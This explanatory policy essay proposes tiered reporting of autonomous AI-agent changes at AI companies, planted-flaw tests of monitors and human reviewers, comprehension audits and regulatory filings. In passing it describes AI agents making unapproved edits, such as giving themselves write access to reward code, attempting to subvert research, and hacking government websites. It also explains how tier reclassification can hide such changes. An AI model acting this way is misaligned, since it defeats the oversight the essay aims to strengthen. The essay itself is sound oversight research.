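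Up to three quarters of the variation in banks' average risk weights came from real differences in what they held, which the weights are meant to reflect, so the findings don't show that weighting is useless. A parallel exercise in the Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* found differences of roughly similar size in the trading assets of 15 banks. The committee also expected some variation in any system that relies on banks' own models. An AI regulator that let each company choose its own weights should expect the same, probably with larger gaps.

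### The unweighted ratio beside them

Regulators kept risk weights but added a measure without them, called the leverage ratio:

leverage ratio = capital ÷ total exposure, with no risk weights

Many banks had borrowed excessively before the 2008 financial crisis while reporting seemingly strong risk-based ratios, according to *Basel III leverage ratio framework*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements. The Basel Committee, which the bank hosts, added the leverage ratio to supplement the risk-based requirements. The committee still describes it as a "backstop" in the version of the rules that took effect in 2023.

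The invented bank shows how a backstop works. Its models raised its risk-based ratio from 5.3% to 8.9%, but its leverage ratio is 2.7% with either set of weights, below the basic international minimum of 3%. The leverage ratio has the opposite weakness, because it gives a government bond and a risky loan the same weight. A bank subject only to the leverage ratio might choose the loan for its higher return.

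An AI company should keep its unweighted share for the same reason, since no choice of weights can alter it. But it is a weaker safeguard than the leverage ratio. Suppose that in quarter B the company moves a system with 200 changes, 190 of them autonomous, from the consequential tier to the notebook tier. The consequential rate drops from 20% to 1.25%, and the fixed-weight index drops from 23.0% to 6.1%, lower than in quarter A. The unweighted share stays at 49.3%, which was not alarming before the move either.

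The raw counts are more useful here because a reader can see that the number of consequential changes falls from 1,000 to 800 while the total stays the same, and can ask where the other 200 went. A company could still hide this drop by making more harmless changes in the top tier, so it should also list every system that has moved between tiers.

### Planted flaws

In all these figures, a change counts as non-autonomous once a person has approved it. In quarter A, people approved 990 of the 1,000 consequential changes. If they approved a tenth of those without reading them, the share of consequential changes that nobody examined rises from 1% to 10.9%, because another 99 took effect without review. How carefully people review changes could easily matter more than the reported rate.

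The test that Pistillo and colleagues propose, in which a company plants flaws among its agents' work, addresses this most directly. They would report a miss rate:

miss rate = planted flaws that neither a monitor nor a person caught ÷ all planted flaws

They point to US medical laboratories, which face sanctions unless they process test samples, whose results the regulator already knows, alongside patients' samples. For AI companies, testing has started with the automated reviewers. Apollo Research has planted failures of varying severity in records of real agent work to see what the automated reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI miss. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers who check the work afterward. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate its human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

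The overall miss rate can fall while human review gets worse. Suppose monitors catch 90 of 100 planted flaws and people catch two of the remaining ten, for a miss rate of 8%. A year later, better monitors catch 95 and people catch none of the other five, so the miss rate falls to 5%. A company should therefore publish, for each tier, how many flaws it planted, how many the monitors caught, and how many of the rest people caught.

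Small counts are a problem here too. If a company plants 20 flaws in Tier 4 and catches them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. To show at 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, the company would have to plant 59 and catch every one. In a quarter with 300 real changes, nearly one in six changes reviewers saw would be fake, and they would soon start looking for fakes. Spreading the test over a year or more would be better.

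Planting a dangerous access rule is also risky, because the rule might take effect. Chan and colleagues describe a safer experiment, in which the company tells an AI system to sabotage work in a closed copy of its research environment and measures how many attempts its oversight catches. This experiment suits Tier 4 better, but a copy is less realistic, and reviewers may behave differently there.

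### Defect records

Chan and colleagues' record of defects in AI-generated work covers real mistakes, whereas planted flaws test reviewers on invented ones. For each sampled piece of work, the company would note what kind of human review it had, how much AI helped with that review, what was wrong, how serious it was, and whether someone found the defect during review, between review and use, or after the work was in use. The company would then report the proportion of work with defects and the time it took to find them for each level of severity.

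The company would need both tier and severity, because the tier reflects what a wrong change could do, while a defect's severity reflects what was wrong with a particular change. For example, a misspelt comment in the reward code is a trivial defect, even though the code is in Tier 3.

Suppose a company samples 500 approved Tier 3 changes and eventually finds serious defects in 40. Reviewers caught 30 of them, and the company found the other 10 later. A quarter of the known defects got past review, which is a more useful figure than the 8% of changes that had a defect.

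Careless review can reduce the number of defects recorded. If reviewers had caught only ten, and 20 others hadn't yet caused visible trouble, the company would have recorded 20 defects instead of 40, and its agents' work would have appeared to improve. Recent quarters will also look better than older ones because people have had less time to find the defects. Counting only the defects found within a fixed period, such as 90 days, makes quarters comparable but leaves out those found later, and some of the worst errors in training and evaluation code went unnoticed for much longer.

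Chan and colleagues add that people may reasonably disagree about what counts as a defect, especially in scientific work, and that existing checks may be better at finding human errors than AI ones. A company's defect rates are therefore more useful for tracking its own Tier 3 over time than for comparing it with a competitor's.

### Comprehension audits

A reviewer may read a change carefully and still not understand it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose testing people's understanding directly. An independent auditor picks a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. A contribution may consist of hundreds of edits. The people who directed the work and accepted its results then explain it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. They may use AI to find and display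 material but not to produce answers, and they get too little notice to learn what they should already know.

At least one of them must thoroughly understand each important part of the design, the code's behaviour and the process behind it. Good familiarity with the results is enough. Nobody has to explain why the model itself behaves as it does, since researchers generally can't. The auditor grades the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and one critical gap is enough for a failure. After a failure, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until the team had closed the gap.

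One of the paper's fictional cases shows what an audit could find that other checks wouldn't. A team has built a program that tests many versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one. People reviewed every pull request, and all the tests passed. The team leader describes the design well and says that the program excludes runs that stop early. The auditor asks to see the code that does this and finds that it instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. A run that stopped early could therefore beat runs that finished. Nobody present knows whether this has happened, and the contribution fails the audit.

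In the other case, an engineer leaves an odd result unexplained and justifies this badly, but knows what was done and admits the weakness when asked. That contribution passes because the engineer understands it, so a high pass rate would not show that the work was free of errors.

The audit also tests the group as a whole, so the contribution passes if the researcher who directed the agent can answer every question, even if the colleague who approved the code only glanced at it. To check the independent approval that Tier 3 requires in the illustrative scheme, the auditor would have to question that colleague separately.

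Nobody has yet tried these audits at an AI company, and Bodkin and colleagues call their grading rules immature. They suggest a three-month pilot of 22 audits, enough for a 90% chance of seeing at least one failure if a tenth of contributions would fail. The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the time to train the auditors and set up their access. Each audit would take auditors around 45 hours, which only Tiers 3 and 4 would justify.

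A company would classify each contribution by the highest-tier rule, then report the number of audits in each tier and how many received each grade. It shouldn't divide the failures by the number of changes, because one contribution may contain hundreds. Bodkin and colleagues would also separate contributions that auditors chose at random from those they chose because something looked wrong. If auditors got better at spotting suspicious work, the failure rate in the second group would rise even if understanding stayed the same.

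### Review in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues also measured how much people review code in public AI projects. They studied 2,135 GitHub repositories from 224 organisations and compared early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. By the last quarter, about 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use. The true share is probably higher, since many tools leave no trace.

The results show how weighting can create or remove a finding. In June 2026, people had reviewed 71.2% of the merged pull requests with signs of AI use and 78.8% of the others. Those figures weight each repository by its number of pull requests. When Bodkin and colleagues weighted repositories by their number of regular contributors instead, the figures were 78.1% and 78.2%, so the gap almost disappeared. Both calculations are correct, but the first describes the typical pull request, while the second is closer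 to the experience of the typical contributor.

The mix of repositories also affects the figures. Some accounts use automation to submit huge numbers of pull requests. People reviewed about half of these pull requests in early 2024 but only 19.8% in June 2026. In the 332 repositories active in every quarter of the study, the June figure was 43.6%, so much of the apparent drop came from changes in which repositories were in the data.

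The clearest decline is in reviewers' comments. For code without signs of AI use, comments per thousand lines fell from 3.96 in early 2024 to 1.82 in June 2026, and for code with such signs they were down to 1.44. Comments also fell in the repositories that were active throughout. Bodkin and colleagues take the decline as a sign of reduced attention.

But the size of the fall depends on whether comments are counted per line or per pull request. The data imply that the average reviewed pull request without signs of AI use grew from about 370 lines to about 600. Comments per pull request fell from about 1.4 to 1.1, which is a drop of about a quarter, compared with a half for comments per line. Reviewers may also have moved their discussions elsewhere or used AI to check the code. The data are good evidence that reviewers comment less on each line, but weaker evidence that they understand less.

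An AI company could calculate the same figures for each tier from its own records. A fall in comments on Tier 1 notebooks would hardly matter, but a similar fall in Tier 3 would be a good reason to plant more flaws in Tier 3 work or choose more of it for comprehension audits.

### One quarter's report by tier

The invented report below puts the measures side by side for one quarter.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
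|---|---|---|---|---|
| All changes | 40,000 | 9,000 | 1,200 | 300 |
| Autonomous changes | 24,000 | 6,300 | 12, each described | 0 |
| Planted flaws | Not tested | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| Caught by monitors | – | 70 | 36 | 14 |
| Caught by people | – | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Serious defects found within 90 days of taking effect | 1 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Random comprehension audits failed | None held | None held | 3 of 15 | 0 of 7 |

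Only 1% of Tier 3 changes were autonomous, but the company's approvals in that tier probably provided much less oversight than this figure suggests. People caught just six of the 24 planted flaws that the monitors missed, and a fifth of the audited contributions failed. Readers still can't calculate how many of the 1,188 approved changes went unexamined, because a careful reviewer can also miss a well-hidden flaw.

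In Tier 2, people caught few flaws because they read only a sample of the changes, so the result mostly reflects the automated checks. Tier 4 looks much better than Tier 3, but seven passes out of seven are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 35%. The company would need several more quarters like this one before it could claim that people understand the Tier 4 changes they approve.

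## What regulators could require and how they could check it

No law yet requires an AI company to file figures like these. California, New York and the European Union have rules on safety reporting for large AI developers, and California's law covers how a company uses its models internally. But each company can decide whether to count the changes its agents make.

### What developers must report now

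California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office says it focuses largely on public reporting of what AI systems can do, their intended uses, their risks and any safety incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), calls the bill's approach "very light-touch".

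The law's strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, catastrophic risks from their own use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks, normally every three months.

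Tiered figures would fit naturally in that summary, but the law doesn't require them. A company could probably comply with a few paragraphs explaining why it considers the risk low.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and to have safety documents.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to send the AI Office a safety and security report on each of their most capable models. The code's list of possible sources of risk includes a model's autonomy and its ability to automate AI research. This list is more relevant to weighting research autonomy than the American laws are, but it concerns the model as a whole, not the systems the model changes.

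None of the three requires a count of autonomous changes broken down by affected system. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that existing and proposed rules mostly do not require specific information about what companies delegate to agents. Sarma and colleagues also found no systematic reporting on the share of research that is automated or on the computing power used in AI-directed experiments.

### Proposals in California and Washington

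California may soon require more disclosure. According to Pistillo and colleagues, a 16 November 2026 report by the state's Government Operations Agency, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends making companies report automation levels, as Anthropic already does voluntarily. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists other recommendations, including that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development and report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

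Neither figure separates work by consequence. Automation levels describe only who does the work, and an edit to an access rule can have serious consequences while using almost no computing power.

The recommendations aren't binding and need legislation (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly once he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). In early December, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reported that the outgoing governor, Gavin Newsom, was planning an order to help state agencies implement new AI rules faster.

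Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the bill would require published safety frameworks, establish organisations to verify companies' claims, and give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers. They include it among the proposals that largely omit specific information about delegation. On 29 August, Representative George Whitesides announced a bipartisan bill to monitor AI systems that improve themselves. But a company could report on self-improvement in detail without revealing who approves changes to its safety monitors.

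Neither bill had become law by late November. If Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will have to introduce them again. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin writes that an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. A presidential veto would be a much bigger obstacle, because overriding one takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

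Pistillo and colleagues suggest a way that reporting could start without a new law. They want the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a federal body, to set up a task force that would quickly write a reporting standard. Companies would send their figures to the government confidentially, publish them in the safety reports that states already require, or both. Independent assessors would check the figures.

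Many of their measures, such as the share of planted flaws that people and monitors miss, would fit into a tiered report. They would also measure the time from an agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. In the OpenAI incident described earlier, nearly all the delay came after the review had begun. Companies would separately report any flags that AI agents resolved without a person.

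This proposal comes closest of the current ones to distinguishing work by consequence, because it separates out the decisions a company reserves for people. However, ordinary work would still be reported by type of task, not by affected system.

### A sample filing

The filing below is an example, and no regulator uses this form. It covers the same invented company and quarter as the earlier report by tier and uses the illustrative four-tier scheme.

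| Line | Entry for the quarter | Decision it would inform |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tier definitions | Same four tiers as last quarter; list of systems available for inspection | Whether the figures are comparable with last quarter's |
| 2. All changes, Tiers 1 to 4 | 40,000; 9,000; 1,200; 300 | Whether the company has enough reviewers |
| 3. Autonomous changes, Tiers 1 to 4 | 24,000; 6,300; 12; 0 | Which systems to inspect first |
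| 4. Exceptions and breaches | Tier 3: nine learning-rate adjustments within an approved range, two emergency stops, one unapproved edit to reward code | Whether to investigate the edit or narrow the range |
| 5. Systems moved between tiers | One experiment template from Tier 3 to Tier 2; two libraries from Tier 2 to Tier 3 | Whether to challenge the downward move |
| 6. Sorting errors | 2,000 random changes from Tiers 1 and 2 rechecked; three belonged in Tier 3 | How far to trust lines 2 and 3 |
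| 7. Planted flaws missed | Tier 3: 18 of 60; Tier 4: 1 of 20 | Whether to require a second reviewer in Tier 3 |
| 8. Comprehension audits failed | Tier 3: 3 of 15; Tier 4: 0 of 7 | Whether to delay a release that relies on the failed work |
| 9. Time from an agent's action to a fix | Median 50 minutes; longest 31 hours | Whether the company could contain an emergency |
| 10. Outside audit | 150 approvals checked and 100 changes traced; two requests for records refused | How much weight to give the other lines |

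Some lines are most useful in combination. Line 6 shows only three errors in 2,000 changes, but Tiers 1 and 2 contain 49,000 changes, so the same error rate would put about 74 Tier 3 changes in too low a tier. About 62% of the changes in those two tiers were autonomous. If that also holds for the misplaced ones, about 45 of them took effect without approval, and the real number of autonomous Tier 3 changes is around 57 instead of 12. This estimate is rough because the sample contained only three errors, and the number of misplaced changes could be anywhere from about 15 to 215. Even so, a regulator should ask for a bigger sample before relying on the figure of 12.

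The regulator can use line 2 for a quick check on the reviewers. The company says that one person approved each of 1,188 Tier 3 changes and two people approved each of 300 Tier 4 changes, which makes 1,788 approvals. At half an hour each, they would take 894 hours, nearly two people's full-time work for the quarter. If the company's records show that the average approval took four minutes, the regulator has good reason to doubt the reviews.

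### Checking the logs

An auditor could start by picking 150 changes at random from the 1,488 in Tiers 3 and 4 that the company says people approved. The auditor would then check that a named reviewer approved each one before it took effect. If 2% of the approvals were missing or late, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one.

However, a sample from the company's own list can't include a change that the company left off. The auditor also has to work in the other direction, from the systems to the list. For example, the auditor could pick edits from the stored history of the reward code and look for each one in the company's list. Suppose the company reported 1,500 changes in the top two tiers but omitted another 60. If the auditor traced 100 changes chosen at random from the systems, the auditor would have a 98% chance of finding at least one omission.

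Both checks depend on records that the company keeps and could alter. As a safeguard, the company could send the regulator a hash of its log every day. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any later edit to the file would produce a different code. The regulator would learn nothing about the contents but could later confirm that the log was the original. The hash can't show that the log was complete, so the auditor would still have to trace changes from the systems.

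### Outside auditors and embedded evaluators

California is already creating a market for this work. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes two recent laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813*, calls the verification organisations "effectively super-auditors" that could assess whether a system goes beyond minimum compliance. Tech trade associations opposed SB 813.

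Auditors who depend on a company for work may be reluctant to criticise it. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them, according to CalMatters. The November report therefore recommends that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. State assignment would stop a company from replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one.

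An independent auditor also needs enough access. Bodkin and colleagues discuss AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the independence and access of outside evaluators. AEF-1 doesn't require access to a company's development process, code or staff, so an evaluator could meet the standard without being able to check any approvals. They also describe four assurance levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. From AAL-2 upwards, auditors have deep access for months and can interview staff about how things work in practice. Checking a tiered filing would require at least the access given at AAL-2.

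Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the company for a long period. Bodkin and colleagues recommend them for comprehension audits, and Pistillo and colleagues report that AI companies and governments have recently shown interest in the idea. Embedded evaluators could notice a change to the reward code and ask its reviewer about it the same day, before anyone had time to prepare an answer. They could also learn about habits that never appear in a log, such as team members approving each other's work unread before a deadline. But evaluators who work with the same people for a year may become reluctant to embarrass them, so they should probably rotate between companies.

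METR's assessment of AI's contribution to research at Anthropic shows the limits of access that a company grants voluntarily. One limit was Anthropic's redactions. Pistillo and colleagues report that METR had also planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devoted to safety, but they don't explain why this check was dropped partway through the assessment.

The dropped check is the more serious gap because it left the computing figure unverified, whereas METR had at least seen the redacted evidence and could take it into account. UA.News describes a reasonable remedy for redactions in the California report, under which auditors would give state regulators their unredacted findings. The public could still get a redacted version. The auditor's report could also list every planned check that didn't take place, who cancelled it and why.

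### Trade secrets, weaknesses and lawsuits

A company may object that a tiered filing would reveal its secrets and weaknesses. The total number of Tier 3 changes reveals little, but a list of every safety monitor and the share of planted flaws it missed would be very useful to an attacker. Chan and colleagues accept that commercial sensitivity may justify sharing some metrics only with auditors or key officials. They recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting and perhaps publish industry-wide totals.

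Lines 2 and 3 of the sample filing could be public. The list of systems could stay at the company, where auditors would inspect it, because attackers also target regulators' computers. Pistillo and colleagues note that AI agents have already tried to hack government websites. Industry-wide totals would protect individual companies but hide which one was responsible for a sudden increase, so the regulator would still need each company's figures.

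Secrecy is also a weaker objection than it was a year ago. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants AI companies to be required to publicly disclose their progress towards self-improvement. A company that supports this requirement can still object to particular lines in a filing, but it can't very convincingly object to disclosure as a whole.

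Companies may worry more about lawsuits. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it had developed and tested advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). A company that expects its filing to be used as evidence in such a case has a reason to look less hard for breaches. The law could reduce this incentive by imposing the heaviest penalties for false or missing entries instead of for the number of breaches a company reports.

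### Comparability, cost and changing categories

Figures from different companies may not be comparable. One company may count ten edits as one change while another counts them as ten, and two companies may put the same kind of system in different tiers. The regulator could set a standard unit, but companies would still interpret it differently.

A regulator could measure the remaining differences in how companies sort changes into tiers by giving every company the same 100 descriptions to sort, much as the Basel Committee tested banks. If one company put 30 of them in the top two tiers and another put 45 there, readers would know not to compare the companies' rates directly, though the figures that companies now publish voluntarily are hardly comparable either. Each company's figures would still be comparable with its own earlier ones, which is enough to show whether its agents are gaining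 freedom in consequential systems.

The comprehension audits account for most of the cost. If each of the 150 approvals takes 20 minutes to check, each of the 100 traced changes an hour, and each of the 2,000 rechecked changes five minutes, those checks take about 317 hours a quarter. The 22 comprehension audits, at 45 hours each, would take another 990. At an assumed $200 an hour, the total is roughly $260,000 a quarter, or a little over $1 million a year. This is about 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to SB 53's strictest duties, but it could be ruinous for a start-up. Small developers should therefore be exempt from most of the filing, even if the state applies some baseline standards to everyone, as the November report recommends.

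Comparisons can also make a careful company seem less safe, because a company that searches thoroughly for autonomous changes will find more of them than one that barely looks. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that new rules shouldn't systematically disadvantage more cautious AI developers. Publishing how many sorting errors and planted flaws each company caught would help readers tell which companies searched thoroughly.

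A company might also move systems down a tier to improve its figures. Line 5 would show the move, but not how much it affected the results. The company should report its figures under both the old and the new tiers for the next four quarters. Suppose agents made 50 autonomous changes to the sample filing's experiment template after it moved to Tier 2. Tier 3 would then have 12 autonomous changes under the new tiers and 62 under the old ones, and the regulator could decide whether the technical reason justified the move.

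The hardest objection to answer is that any categories will soon be out of date. A law that named "reward code" might not cover whatever replaces it in two years. Banking regulators have long supervised statistical models, but their 2026 guidance on the subject excludes generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving", as Bodkin and colleagues point out.

The best response is to put the test in the law and the list of systems in a standard that an agency can update. The law could require companies to report human approval figures for any system that can alter what a model learns, what a monitor detects or what an agent may do. Under California's SB 53, the state's Department of Technology similarly recommends each year whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". Frequent updates would interrupt the trend in the figures, though, so companies would again have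 to report under both the old and new versions for a while.

### Permission lists and incident reports instead

A regulator might do better to ask for permission lists and incident reports instead of ratios. A permission list shows what agents may do without approval before they do it, while a ratio covers only the past quarter. An incident report describes a real failure, and a company can't dilute it by making thousands of harmless changes. Unlike a ratio, neither requires anyone to decide what counts as one change.

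The case for starting with incident reports is strong. Chan and colleagues' suggestions for confidential reporting to governments include AI's part in high-stakes decisions and attempts by AI systems to subvert research, but not the share of changes made autonomously. Incident reports are also politically easier to require. Wiblin sees signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress could win enough votes to override a veto.

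A list of what agents are permitted to do doesn't show how often they do it. Suppose a company lets agents adjust the learning rate of a training run within an approved range. The list entry would be the same whether agents did this nine times in a quarter or 9,000. At 9,000, people would have little idea how the company was training its models, even if every adjustment followed the rules. Incident reports wouldn't reveal this either, because no one would have noticed anything going wrong. A company with poor monitoring might also have no incidents to report.

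The most useful information for regulators depends on the tier. In Tier 4, a description of each autonomous change is already close to an incident report, and a ratio adds almost nothing. In Tier 1, neither a ratio nor a detailed list is worth much of a regulator's time. A count of autonomous changes is most useful in Tier 3, where a company may allow exceptions that gradually become normal practice. A sensible first law would therefore require a permission list, incident reports and the number of autonomous changes in Tiers 3 and 4. The rest of the sample filing could wait until regulators knew whether they used those figures.

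### What a figure should trigger

A regulator also has to decide what to do when a metric gets worse. Bodkin and colleagues found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had proposed thresholds at which its published metrics on automated research would trigger limits.

Thresholds are hard to set. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, some of whom doubted that anyone could define a useful red line for automated research. One said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk it is supposed to represent. This is a good argument against halting a company's research because one percentage has passed a limit, but a much weaker argument against asking the company for an explanation.

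The response to a rise in autonomous changes should depend on the size of the rise, because small counts vary widely by chance. If a company averages two autonomous changes to Tier 4 per quarter, as in the earlier example, a trigger set at three or more would go off by chance in 32% of quarters. A trigger set at six or more would go off by chance in under 2% of quarters, but if the average tripled to six, it would miss the increase in 45% of quarters, compared with 6% for the lower trigger. It makes sense to use both, requiring a written explanation at three changes and an inspection at six.

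A single unapproved change, such as an agent giving itself write access to the reward code, can also deserve a response, whatever the average is.

Comprehension audits are more targeted, because a failure pauses only the work that people could not explain and any release that depends on it. Under Bodkin and colleagues' proposal, repeated failures would suspend the responsible unit's authority to release its work, and the company would have to roll back affected releases and add safeguards. Failure could still be very expensive if the work were part of a major model, which would put pressure on the auditor to pass it.

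Fist and colleagues propose that the government set thresholds for when automated research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. They also want rules to target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. Regulators can't identify those activities from a single autonomy share, but counts by consequence tier could help.

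The same applies to California's proposed power to cap self-improvement. If the state knew only the overall share of work that is automated, it could do little except limit automation in general, including harmless work on notebooks. Figures for each tier would let it require stricter human approval for changes to training code and monitors without restricting work on notebooks.

Quarterly figures arrive weeks after the quarter ends, too late to inform a decision on an emergency shutdown. According to UA.News, California's proposal would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control before a shutdown. The time a company takes to review and fix problems could be more useful if the company reported it during an incident. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a sharp increase in this time, as flags arrive faster than people can deal with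 them, could be a sign that a government should step in.
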